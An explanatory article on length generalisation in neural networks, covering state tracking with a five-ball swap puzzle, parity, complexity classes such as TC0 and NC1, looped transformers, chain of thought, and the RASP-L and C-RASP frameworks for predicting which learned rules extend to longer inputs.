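# Length generalisation in neural networks: how computation must grow with input size

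## Problem size, difficulty and the computation a network performs

Length generalisation is the ability of a neural network to give correct answers on inputs larger than any in its training data. The size of a problem, n, is the length of its input, such as the number of digits in a sum, nodes in a graph or variables in a formula. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on instances up to some size N, and a test of length generalisation uses instances larger than N. The sizes in the training data are called the training range. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), networks learn to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and are tested on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. The gap is wider in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026), which trains networks on lengths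 up to 51 and tests them on lengths up to 511. The paper also chooses which version of each network to keep without using any input longer than 51. Choosing the version that did best on longer inputs would have made those inputs a kind of training data.

The rule for adding with carries works for numbers of any length. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) apply the same standard to models in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, where a model length-generalises perfectly if it solves the task at every length after training only up to some finite length N. They argue that such a model would have learned the correct algorithm rather than a spurious one that happens to work at certain lengths. A finite test cannot establish this, but it can measure how far past N the model stays accurate.

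Researchers had studied length generalisation in smaller, specialised networks for years before Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied it systematically in language models, in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. They were motivated by fields such as theorem proving and mathematics, where long problems tend to be both hard and scarce, so a model has to learn from short ones. They proposed measuring a problem's length by the number of changes made to an initial state. The model is given that state and the list of changes, and must work out the final state. One of their two tasks was parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Each 1 flips the answer. They trained four versions of Google's LaMDA model, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. All four failed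 beyond the training range in much the same way.

Anil and colleagues attributed the failure to shortcuts. The models seemed to count the ones and compare the count with thresholds learned in training, instead of following the flips from left to right. Another possible cause is the amount of computation, because a larger model has more layers but still uses the same number for 40 bits as for 10.

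### Five people and five balls

A task of the same form is small enough to work by hand. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour. They swap balls in pairs, n times, and the question is who holds which ball at the end. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained networks on this puzzle with 2 to 10 swaps and tested them on 11 to 80. The networks received the starting assignment and the list of swaps, and training told them only the correct final assignment, never the ones in between. Here are three swaps:

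| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | blue | green | yellow | orange |
| Ann and Ben swap | blue | red | green | yellow | orange |
| Ben and Cleo swap | blue | green | red | yellow | orange |
| Cleo and Dan swap | blue | green | yellow | red | orange |

The red ball travels from Ann to Dan by way of Ben and Cleo. If the same three swaps happen in reverse order, Ann ends with yellow, Ben with red, Cleo with blue and Dan with green, so everyone except Eve ends with a different ball than in the original order. Counting how often each pair swapped therefore can't determine who ends with which ball, because the counts are the same in both orders.

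Leaving out any one swap also changes the answer. Without the first swap, Ann keeps red and Dan ends up with blue. In general, the two balls that should have been swapped each follow the other's route from then on, so exactly two of the five people finish with the wrong ball.

Tasks of this kind are called state tracking. Restricting the moves to swaps of two objects loses no generality because, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, any rearrangement is a series of swaps. They also explain that five is a good number of objects because a researcher can convert any other task in a broad family of state-tracking problems into one about rearranging five objects. The choice of objects doesn't matter, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses an apple, a banana, a cat, a dog and a hat.

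The puzzle also shows why the choice of score matters. Accuracy per output scores each person separately, while exact match counts an answer as correct only when all five are right. A network that overlooks exactly one swap in every test would score 60% per person and 0% on exact match. A network that guesses at random would get 20% per person but, with 120 possible arrangements, under 1% on exact match. On 20 to 40 swaps, one of Jung and colleagues' networks also showed a gap, placing 36.1% of the balls correctly but getting 4.6% of the full assignments right.

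This gap widens as the output gets longer. If a network gets each digit of a 60-digit answer right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right only about 55% of the time. Fan and colleagues require the whole output to match exactly, and so does *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, which counts a correct sum as wrong if its end marker is missing. Exact match seems the right standard for claiming that a network has learned a procedure, since a correct procedure gets every digit right. Per-digit accuracy is also worth reporting, because it distinguishes a network that gets a few digits wrong from one that does no better than chance. For parity, the answer is a single bit, so the two scores are the same and random guessing gets 50%.

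### Size and difficulty

The size of a problem instance does not determine its difficulty. A maze made of one corridor of 10,000 squares, with no side passages, requires no decisions, and walking from one end to the other takes 9,999 steps. A logic formula with 40 true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "x₁ is true or x₇ is false or x₁₂ is true", fits on a page. Solving it means finding values that meet every condition at once, and trying every combination takes up to 2⁴⁰ attempts, about 1.1 trillion.

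Instance difficulty is the number of computation steps that a given instance needs, and it can vary between instances of equal size. If one condition requires x₁ to be true and another requires it to be false, the formula clearly has no solution. Good solvers prune the search so well that they solve most formulas with 40 variables easily, and only the crudest method might have to check all of the roughly one trillion possible assignments. Such problems may not require exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method, for formulas with three variables per condition, whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for any fixed c above zero. OpenAI had announced a similar algorithm a day earlier. This changes little for any formula that a person could write down. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm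 remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions.

The ball puzzle is appealing partly because its difficulty mostly rises with its size. But a long list can still be easy. If the list consists of Ann and Ben swapping 80 times, for example, the solver only needs to notice that 80 is even.

Anil and colleagues found the same distinction in their other task, in which the model reads a short Python program that sets true-or-false variables line by line and must give the value of the last one. Some programs have many lines but only a short chain of dependencies leading to that last variable. The length of the chain predicted the model's success better than the number of operations did. The model did well on programs with more operations than any in training, provided the chain was no longer than those in training. A test that varies only input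 size can therefore overstate how well a network generalises, if its long instances happen to be easy.

### Work, depth and memory

"Amount of computation" can mean work, depth or memory. Work is the total number of arithmetic operations a network performs on an input. Depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another. Memory is the amount of information the computation must hold at any one time.

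Adding up 1,000 numbers shows how work, depth and memory differ. The work is 999 additions in any order. Someone who adds the numbers one at a time needs a depth of 999 and has to remember only a running total. A team could instead add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. This reduces the depth to 10 rounds, but the team has to store 500 partial sums after the first round. Whether a problem can be rearranged this way matters a great deal for networks, which do many operations quickly in parallel but are slow at long sequences of them.

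How fast the work grows with n matters more than how much work any one size takes. Growth is polynomial if the work grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if each extra unit of size multiplies the work by a constant factor.

| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion |
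| 80 | 6,400 | 512,000 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

At n = 10 the last two columns are almost equal, so small instances don't show how far the columns diverge as n grows. A machine that does a billion steps a second takes about 18 minutes to do 2⁴⁰ steps and about 38 million years to do 2⁸⁰.

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by such measures, and three of the classes matter here:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
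- NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time; Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, slow to fill in and quick to check.
- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, if they consist of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

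No one has proved whether P and NP are the same class. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog *Computational Complexity*, ranked this as the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes the two classes differ.

### Four ways of computing

The transformer is the design behind today's language models. It splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. In each layer, attention combines information from other tokens into a weighted average for each token, with more weight on better matches, and a small network then processes each token's vector separately. Attention by itself compares contents and ignores order, so designers usually add a positional encoding, a pattern of numbers that marks each token's place. This is one source of trouble with longer inputs, because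 if training stopped at position 50, the pattern for position 300 never appeared in training. Since every token may attend to every other, the work in a layer grows roughly as n² for an input of n tokens. However, a fixed-depth transformer sends every input through the same number of layers and answers without writing intermediate steps, which limits what it can compute on long inputs.

The input to a graph network is a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges, and each node holds a vector as its state. In each round, every node receives messages from its neighbours and uses them to update its state. All nodes use the same update rule, so the same weights can be applied to a graph of any size. But information moves only one edge per round. If each square of the corridor maze is a node, information about the exit takes 9,999 rounds to reach the entrance, and a network that stops after 20 cannot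 tell whether the corridor connects the two or leads to a dead end.

A looped network applies one block of layers again and again with the same weights. Jung and colleagues write it as

$$H_0 = 0, \qquad H_k = F(H_{k-1} + E(x)), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Here E(x) is the input in vector form, F is the block, H is the set of vectors that the block revises on each pass, and K is the number of passes. Adding E(x) on every pass keeps the original problem available to the block. K can change from one input to the next without any new weights, so a halting rule has to set it. Jung and colleagues made K equal to the number of swaps. They compared a looped network built on a single layer with a seven-layer fixed-depth transformer, and matched the two for computation, at averages of about 42 and 45 million operations per example over the training range. On 40 swaps, the looped network runs its layer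 40 times, while the transformer still runs only seven layers.

Chain of thought adds depth by having the model write intermediate steps as tokens and read them back before it answers. Anil and colleagues call the space for these steps a scratchpad. The network is usually an ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers, as Fan and colleagues note, but each new token takes another pass through all of them, and that pass can build on everything written so far. The text also serves as memory. In the ball puzzle, a model could write out all five holders after every swap, so that each new line requires only one exchange from the line before. Eighty swaps then take eighty lines, and an error in one line carries into the lines after it.

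## Why the computation has to grow, and how fast

If a network performs less computation than a task requires at some size, it must get some inputs of that size wrong, however it was trained. The argument has three steps:

1. Fix a task and a size n. Let D(n) be the smallest depth, and W(n) the smallest amount of work, with which any computation answers every input of size n correctly.
2. A trained network running on inputs of size n is itself a computation, with some depth d(n) and some work w(n).
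3. Suppose d(n) is below D(n), or w(n) is below W(n). If the network were right on every input of size n, it would be a correct computation smaller than the smallest one, which is impossible. So it answers at least one input wrongly.

The task requires D and W, and the network has d and w. The argument doesn't use the network's weights, so it holds for every setting of them. If a network's depth is fixed at 32 layers while the depth a task requires keeps rising with n, the network must start to fail at some input size.

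To compare the depth a task needs with the depth a network has, we have to count the same kind of operation for both. Adding 1,000 numbers in pairs takes 10 rounds, but an attention layer averages 1,000 tokens in one step, so we can't work out how many layers a transformer needs from the pairwise count. We also have to limit the total work, because a table with 2ⁿ rows would answer any yes-or-no question about n bits in a couple of steps, but nobody could build one for n = 100. Theorists therefore usually ask how much depth a task needs when the work is polynomial in n, and from here on D(n) means that depth.

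The argument shows that a network needs enough depth, but not that enough depth will make it generalise. A looped network that makes 40 passes has enough depth for 40 swaps of the balls, but if its weights encode a rule that only fits the training range, the extra passes just repeat the wrong rule. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues worked out how large a transformer has to be for various graph problems. They warn that "expressivity does not imply learnability", meaning that training may never find a solution the network can represent.

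D(n) is also a worst case, and some inputs of size n need far less, such as a list in which the same two people swap 80 times. If hard instances are rare in practice, a network with too little computation for the worst case may still do well on most inputs. Fortnow makes a similar point about NP on the blog Computational Complexity, writing that even if P and NP differ, solvers and neural networks could work fine on the problems people care about.

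### Supply and demand

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, write one attention operation as

$$f(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(Q(X)\,K(X)^{\mathsf T}\right)V(X).$$

X has one row for each of the n tokens. Multiplying Q(X) by the transpose of K(X) gives an n-by-n table of scores. Softmax turns each row into weights that add up to 1, and these weights determine how much of each token's content, V(X), goes into the average. The work grows as n² because the table has n² entries. The work in the rest of the layer grows in proportion to n and makes up most of the total on short inputs.

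The next table follows from the definitions of the networks. It ignores constant factors and assumes that a graph's number of edges grows in proportion to its number of nodes.

| Network | Depth at n | Work at n | Depth at 10n | Work at 10n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, L layers | L | L·n² | unchanged | 100 times |
| Graph network, R rounds, e edges | R | R·e | unchanged | 10 times |
| Graph network, n rounds | n | n·e | 10 times | 100 times |
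| Looped transformer, log₂ n passes | log₂ n | n² log₂ n | 3 or 4 more passes | somewhat over 100 times |
| Looped transformer, n passes | n | n³ | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Chain of thought, n written tokens, L layers | L·n | L·n² | 10 times | 100 times |

When the input is ten times longer, a fixed-depth transformer does a hundred times as much arithmetic but takes no more sequential steps. A looped transformer with n passes and a chain of thought with n tokens both gain depth in proportion to n. The loop does more arithmetic, because each pass recomputes all n² attention scores, whereas each new token in the chain is compared only with the tokens before it.

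Tasks that sound similar can need very different amounts of computation. In the majority task, the network must decide whether a string of bits has more ones than zeros. In circuit evaluation, it receives a diagram of logic gates along with the input bits and must compute the circuit's output.

| Task | Depth, if work is polynomial | Work of a good step-by-step method |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | constant | n |
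| State tracking (five balls, n swaps) | log n is enough; constant depth probably is not | n |
| Graph connectivity (is there a path from s to t?) | log n is enough; constant depth probably is not | nodes plus edges |
| Circuit evaluation | probably more than any fixed power of log n | number of gates and wires |
| Satisfiability | probably no depth is enough | probably more than any polynomial |

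Majority needs one layer at any length. If a token attends equally to all the others, it receives the fraction of ones and can compare that with a half. Only the precision of the numbers has to grow, because 501 ones out of 1,000 is closer to a half than 6 out of 10. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues similarly found that one layer can count a graph's nodes or check whether a given edge exists.

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a logic formula has a solution. When the number of variables per condition is fixed, the fastest proven method takes roughly $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This still grows far faster than any polynomial.

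The word "probably" is in the table because proving that a problem needs a certain amount of computation means ruling out every method that uses less. Fortnow writes that a proof that P and NP differ would have to show, among other things, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on a problem such as finding a large group of mutual friends. Showing that log n depth is enough is easier, because it only requires giving one method that uses it.

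### Why fixed-depth transformers lie in TC0

Every problem that a fixed-depth transformer can solve at all input lengths belongs to TC0, the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. The proof converts the transformer into such a circuit layer by layer.

Suppose every number in the network has a fixed multiple of log n bits, a common assumption that Sanford and colleagues also make. If each token's vector has a fixed number of entries, the whole vector takes up c·log₂ n bits for some constant c. It can then have at most

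$$2^{c\log_2 n} = n^c$$

different values, which is a polynomial number. Whatever the network computes from one or two vectors, such as an attention score, could therefore come from a lookup table with polynomially many rows. A circuit can read such a table in a fixed number of levels.

The remaining step is to compute the sum over all tokens inside attention. Together, n gates with thresholds from 1 to n determine exactly how many of n bits are ones. Counting the ones in each binary place of n numbers this way, then combining the counts, gives the sum of the numbers in a few more levels. A whole layer therefore becomes a fixed number of levels with polynomially many gates. L layers become L times as many levels, which doesn't depend on n.

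What a transformer can compute depends on how its attention works. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) reviews results for idealised versions of attention. If each token can attend only to its single best match, the transformer is limited to the class AC0 and can't compute parity at all lengths. If each token averages over tied best matches, the limit is TC0, a more powerful class.

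Parity is in TC0, since a circuit can count the ones and check whether the count is odd. So the TC0 limit can't explain why Anil and colleagues' models failed at parity beyond the training range. Researchers use other tools, such as C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, to predict whether training will find a rule that also works on longer inputs.

Tracking five balls is a better candidate for a task that truly needs more depth, because a list of swaps can act as a logic gate. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo start with red, blue and green balls. If Ann and Ben swap, then Ben and Cleo, then Ann and Ben again, then Ben and Cleo again, they end with green, red and blue. Without the two Ann–Ben swaps, the two Ben–Cleo swaps cancel out and everyone ends with their original ball. The same happens without the two Ben–Cleo swaps. So if the list includes the Ann–Ben swaps only when a bit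 x is 1, and the Ben–Cleo swaps only when a bit y is 1, the balls end up out of place only when both bits are 1, which means the list computes "x and y".

In the 1980s David Barrington proved that with five objects one can nest such constructions without limit, and so turn any logic formula into a polynomial-length list of rearrangements. (With four objects or fewer, the nesting eventually fails.) A fixed-depth transformer that tracked five balls at every length could therefore evaluate every formula, and TC0 would equal NC1, the class of problems that such formulas can express. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, but no one has proved it, so the claim that fixed-depth transformers can't track state at every length depends on this conjecture.

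### Combining swaps in a tree

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, found that if constant depth is too little for state tracking, depth only needs to grow as about log n. The network combines swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on.

Suppose Ann and Ben swap balls, then Ben and Cleo, then Cleo and Dan, then Dan and Eve. The first two swaps combine into one rearrangement, in which Ann gets Ben's ball, Ben gets Cleo's and Cleo gets Ann's. The last two combine into another, in which Cleo gets Dan's ball, Dan gets Eve's and Eve gets Cleo's. Two workers can work out these rearrangements at the same time, without knowing who holds which ball. A third worker then applies the first rearrangement and then the second to the starting colours, and finds that Ann ends with blue, Ben with green, Cleo with yellow, Dan with orange and Eve with red, the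 same result as doing the swaps one at a time.

This works because the swaps can be grouped in any way, as long as they stay in order. Combining two stretches of swaps also takes little computation, however long they are. Five balls have only 120 possible arrangements, so even a stretch of a thousand swaps has one of 120 overall effects, and two stretches can be combined with one lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

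Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a looped transformer can do this. At first every token is "active" and holds its own swap. At each level, every active token reads what the nearest earlier active token holds and combines it with its own. Then every second active token becomes inactive, and each remaining one covers a stretch twice as long as before. The marker at the end of the input collects any stretches left over when n is not a power of two.

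Most of the layers determine which tokens stay active. Each token counts the active tokens up to its own position and checks whether the count is even. The division routine for this check takes 7 layers. The full construction repeats a block of 8 layers $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ times ($\log_2 n$ rounded up to a whole number) and adds 9 layers at the end. If every layer can have its own weights, the designer can write the right spacing into each one, and $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers are enough.

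| Input length | Doublings | Layers, one repeated block | Layers, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 41 | 21 |
| 80 | 7 | 65 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 89 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 169 | 85 |

Using one pass per swap, as Jung and colleagues' networks do, would be simpler for short lists, but the tree is far shallower for a million swaps. The repeated block also uses the same weights at every length, unlike an earlier log-depth construction by other researchers. A single set of weights can therefore be correct for inputs of any length, provided that something sets the number of repetitions to match the input length.

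The theorem covers all regular languages, meaning every yes-or-no task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading the input once from left to right. The ball puzzle is one of these tasks, with 120 states.

### Finding paths by doubling

Merrill and Sabharwal treat graph connectivity in a similar way. Their network keeps a table that records, for every pair of nodes, whether it has found a path between them. At the start, the table contains only the direct edges and each node's trivial path to itself. At each repetition, the network adds a path from i to j if the table already has a path from i to some midpoint k and another from k to j. The table contains all connections of up to two edges after one repetition, four after two, and eight after three.

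In the corridor maze of 10,000 squares, a graph network needs 9,999 rounds to connect the entrance to the exit. The transformer needs only 14 repetitions, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which exceeds 9,999. However, the construction also gives it n³ blank tokens as working space, one for every combination of start, midpoint and end. For this maze that is a trillion tokens, and ordinary attention over them would compute about 10²⁴ scores per layer. The construction replaces a long sequence of steps with so much parallel work that it is impractical for solving a corridor.

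Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky use far fewer tokens, because their input is just the list of edges, without blank tokens. They compare the transformer to a cluster of computers, each with limited memory, that exchange messages in rounds. They prove that a transformer can imitate R rounds of such a cluster with R + 1 layers, using attention to deliver the messages. From known cluster methods for connectivity, it follows that transformers can find the connected parts of a graph with a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the diameter, the greatest distance between two nodes in the same part. However, they let the small network at each token compute any function, so the number of layers leaves out some of the computation.

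The diameter D measures how difficult an instance is. In the corridor, D is 9,999. In a friendship network of 10,000 people where everyone is within eight steps of everyone else, D is 8, so about three doublings cover every path.

They also have evidence that, in the worst case, the number of layers can't grow more slowly than log n. Researchers conjecture that clusters with limited memory need about log n rounds to distinguish one ring of n nodes from two separate rings of n/2 nodes, which look the same up close. Because a cluster can also imitate a transformer, the conjecture implies that transformers of moderate width need about log n layers. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues extended this lower bound to a family of related problems, such as checking whether a graph is bipartite, meaning its nodes can be split into two groups with no edges inside either. They also showed that log n layers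 are enough to find shortest paths, but their construction needs wider vectors, whose width grows slightly faster than the square root of the input size.

### Width and written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer stays in TC0 if its depth is fixed and its width grows polynomially with n, because the equivalent circuit still has constant depth and polynomially many gates. Adding polynomially many blank tokens also keeps it in TC0. If state tracking is outside TC0, as most theorists believe, then width has to grow faster than any polynomial to make up for the missing depth.

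A transformer that writes only log n steps of chain of thought still can't solve anything outside TC0. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are $V^{\log_2 n} = n^{\log_2 V}$ possible texts of log₂ n tokens, which is only polynomially many. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, testing whether the transformer would have written each token at that point. Only one text passes, and the circuit outputs that text's answer. State tracking therefore needs more than log n written steps, and one step per swap is always enough.

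Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that adding depth is more efficient than adding written steps. This is true when efficiency is measured by the number of sequential steps, but written steps take slightly less total work. By the table of supplies above, writing n tokens takes about n² operations, while log n passes over the whole input take about n² log n. Loops are attractive when the hardware can process many tokens at once, because the number of sequential steps then limits its speed.

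### What trained networks reach

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers, without loops, to see whether depth matters as much in practice. Each input token was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and at every token the model had to output the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. They trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. For each model they recorded the last position, n, at which it was at least 95% accurate, and for each network size they kept the best of several runs.

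One group of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. The results closely fit two formulas, with d for the number of layers and w for the width:

$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7.$$

The first formula predicts that a 6-layer network can handle about 23 tokens and a 24-layer network about 310. Each doubling of the length takes 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction with separate weights. The second formula predicts that doubling the width adds only about 7 tokens. A 6-layer network would need a width of around 2⁴⁹ to match the 24-layer one, though four widths are too few to trust an extrapolation that far.

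The models were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens but still failed after a few dozen or a few hundred. Limited depth would explain this, and unfamiliar length is an unlikely cause. Because the failures occurred within the training range, the experiment doesn't measure length generalisation. A 24-layer model trained on sequences of 20 tokens might have enough depth for 300 tokens and still fail at 30.

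Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky saw a similar pattern in a task where the model follows a chain of k lookups through a text. In theory, the model's depth has to grow with log k, and the transformers they trained showed the same depth threshold.

### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

Unless TC0 equals NC1, a fixed-depth transformer can't track state for inputs of every length, but it can up to some length. Merrill and Sabharwal used their layer counts to calculate what input lengths models of common depths could handle. Many smaller language models have 32 layers, and larger ones such as the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 have 80.

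The paper's introduction gives maximum input lengths of 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80. Those figures are too high for the paper's own construction, which needs $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers, because they leave out the rounding up of $\log_2 n$. The correct maximums are 64 for 32 layers and 262,144 for 80. Either way, the larger model has 2.5 times as many layers and handles inputs about 4,000 times as long, since every four extra layers double the length.

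For connectivity, they calculate that 32 layers can handle graphs of 128 nodes and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. They describe the limits at 80 layers as "practically unbounded". That is true of depth, but the total work would become the limit much sooner, because the construction needs n³ blank tokens, or about 2 million for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

Transformers can also exceed these lengths. The construction shows that a 24-layer transformer can track state up to length 16, but the trained 24-layer models managed about 310, so training must have found a method that needs fewer layers. The theory does establish that the maximum length L layers can track grows at least exponentially with L. An 80-layer transformer that had learned the tree would appear to generalise perfectly in any test of up to a quarter of a million swaps. If an 80-layer transformer trained on 10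 swaps fails at 50, a lack of depth is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

### Problems that resist parallel computation

The tree works for the ball puzzle because any sequence of swaps, however long, has one of only 120 possible effects. Circuit evaluation has no such compact summary. In a circuit with n levels of n gates each, the wires between the top and bottom halves can carry any of 2ⁿ patterns of bits. To summarise the bottom half without knowing the top half's output, a network would have to list a result for each pattern, or about 10²⁴ entries when n = 80.

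Circuit evaluation is P-complete, which means that a fast parallel method can rewrite every problem in P as circuit evaluation. If a network of logarithmic depth and polynomial size could evaluate all circuits, every polynomial-time algorithm would have a fast parallel version. P would then equal NC, the class of problems solvable with polynomial work and a depth of at most some fixed power of log n. Most theorists doubt this, though it's another open question. Merrill and Sabharwal list other P-complete problems that log-depth transformers probably can't solve, including checking whether a set of rules such as "if a and b are true, then c is true" is consistent.

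These problems are easy for an ordinary computer. A laptop evaluates a circuit with a million gates in a fraction of a second by going through the gates in order. They are harder for a neural network because each level of the circuit needs the results of the one before. No known general method avoids going through most of the levels in sequence while keeping the total work polynomial, so we should expect a network that needs 80 passes for a circuit with 80 levels to need about 800 passes for one with 800 levels.

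## Which solutions a fixed-depth transformer extends to longer inputs

A transformer with enough layers for a task can still fail on longer inputs, because many different rules give the same answers on short ones. Suppose the task is majority and the training strings have up to 50 bits. The rule "more than 51% are ones" is correct on all of them. It first fails at 51 bits, on strings with 26 ones.

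For parity, a network can count the ones and look the count up in a list, where 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 mean "odd" and every other count means "even". This works on all strings of up to 20 bits, but it labels a string of 21 ones "even". The models of Anil and colleagues seemed to use thresholds on the count in this way. Other rules depend on position. A network trained on ten-digit sums could learn a separate rule for each of the ten places and so have no rule for the eleventh.

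Larger models and more examples don't reliably improve length generalisation. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit addition couldn't add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit addition did let models add 60-digit numbers, though adding examples beyond a certain point made little difference. To predict whether a model will handle longer inputs, we therefore need to predict which of the many rules that fit the training data it will learn.

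### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that training tends to pick the rule that is simplest for a transformer to carry out. To measure simplicity they adapted RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Their version, RASP-L, restricts how programs can use positions. Each line translates into at most one transformer layer, and the language has no loops, because a transformer can't add layers for a longer input. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to length-generalise under three conditions:

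- A single transformer can do the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes how.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

In one of their tasks, the prompt contains two numbers and the model has to count from one to the other. Given 2 and 5, for example, it should write 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program can do this at any length by finding the two endpoints, reading the latest number written, and adding one unless it has reached the end. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens were almost perfect at 100. Those trained on 60 or more were almost perfect at 150, the longest length tested.

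Zhou and colleagues claim only that short programs predict success, not that the trained weights resemble the translated program. Their conjecture was hard to refute. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that nobody had fully formalised RASP-L, so there was no clear way to prove that a task lacks a program, and someone who failed to find a short one might not have looked hard enough.

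### Programs that count

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is simple enough for such proofs. A C-RASP program is a fixed list of lines, each of which computes a value at every input position i. A line can check which symbol is at position i, combine earlier true-or-false values with "and" and "not", or count the positions up to i where an earlier line is true. It can also add, subtract and compare counts. The program's answer is the value of its last line at the last position.

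The program for majority has three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
C_1(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_1(j)\\
C_0(i) &:= \#[j \le i]\; Q_0(j)\\
M(i) &:= C_1(i) > C_0(i)
\end{aligned}
$$

Q₁(j) is true if bit j is a one, and Q₀(j) if it is a zero. The symbol # means "the number of positions for which". (Huang and colleagues also accept ties, so they write ≥ in the last line.) On the string 01101 the program computes:

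| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ones so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Zeros so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More ones? | no | no | yes | no | yes |

A transformer can run this program with the same weights at any length by using the equal attention described earlier to compare fractions instead of counts.

Counting can also check some facts about order, because one line of a program can count the positions where an earlier comparison was true. To check whether brackets match, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks a violation wherever there are more closing than opening brackets. It accepts the string if there are no violations and the totals are equal. The string "())(" has equal totals but a violation at the third bracket.

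### Why parity has no program

Consider strings made only of ones. The right answer for parity alternates between odd and even as the string grows. Huang and colleagues proved that the answer of any C-RASP program eventually stops changing on such strings:

1. A line that checks the symbol has the same value everywhere, because all the symbols are the same.
2. A count of the places where that line is true either grows by one at each position or stays at zero.
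3. A comparison between sums of such counts amounts to asking whether a·i + b ≥ 0, for some fixed numbers a and b. As i grows, this becomes permanently true or permanently false.
4. If a later line counts the places where the comparison holds, then from that point on its count also grows steadily or stays the same, and steps 2 and 3 apply again.

A C-RASP program has finitely many lines, so beyond some input length all their values have stopped changing. Parity keeps changing as the input grows, so no C-RASP program computes it at every length. A program can compute parity for up to 20 bits by checking the number of 1s against a list of the odd numbers from 1 to 19. That list has ten entries, and inputs of up to 40 bits would need twenty.

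The ball puzzle has no program either. Any string of bits can be turned into a ball puzzle by replacing each 1 with a swap between Ann and Ben, and each 0 with a swap between Dan and Eve. Ann ends with her red ball exactly when the number of ones is even, so a program for the puzzle would also solve parity, which has no program. Unlike the TC0 argument, this proof doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture. However, a fixed-depth transformer can solve parity at any chosen length, so the lack of a program means only that the transformer is unlikely to extend its solution to longer inputs.

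Huang and colleagues ruled out copying arbitrary strings by measuring how much information can pass from the first half of an input to the second. A program that keeps 20 counts over 1,000 symbols, at about ten bits per count, can carry about 200 bits forward, but copying 1,000 random bits requires carrying all 1,000. They ruled out adding two n-digit numbers for a similar reason.

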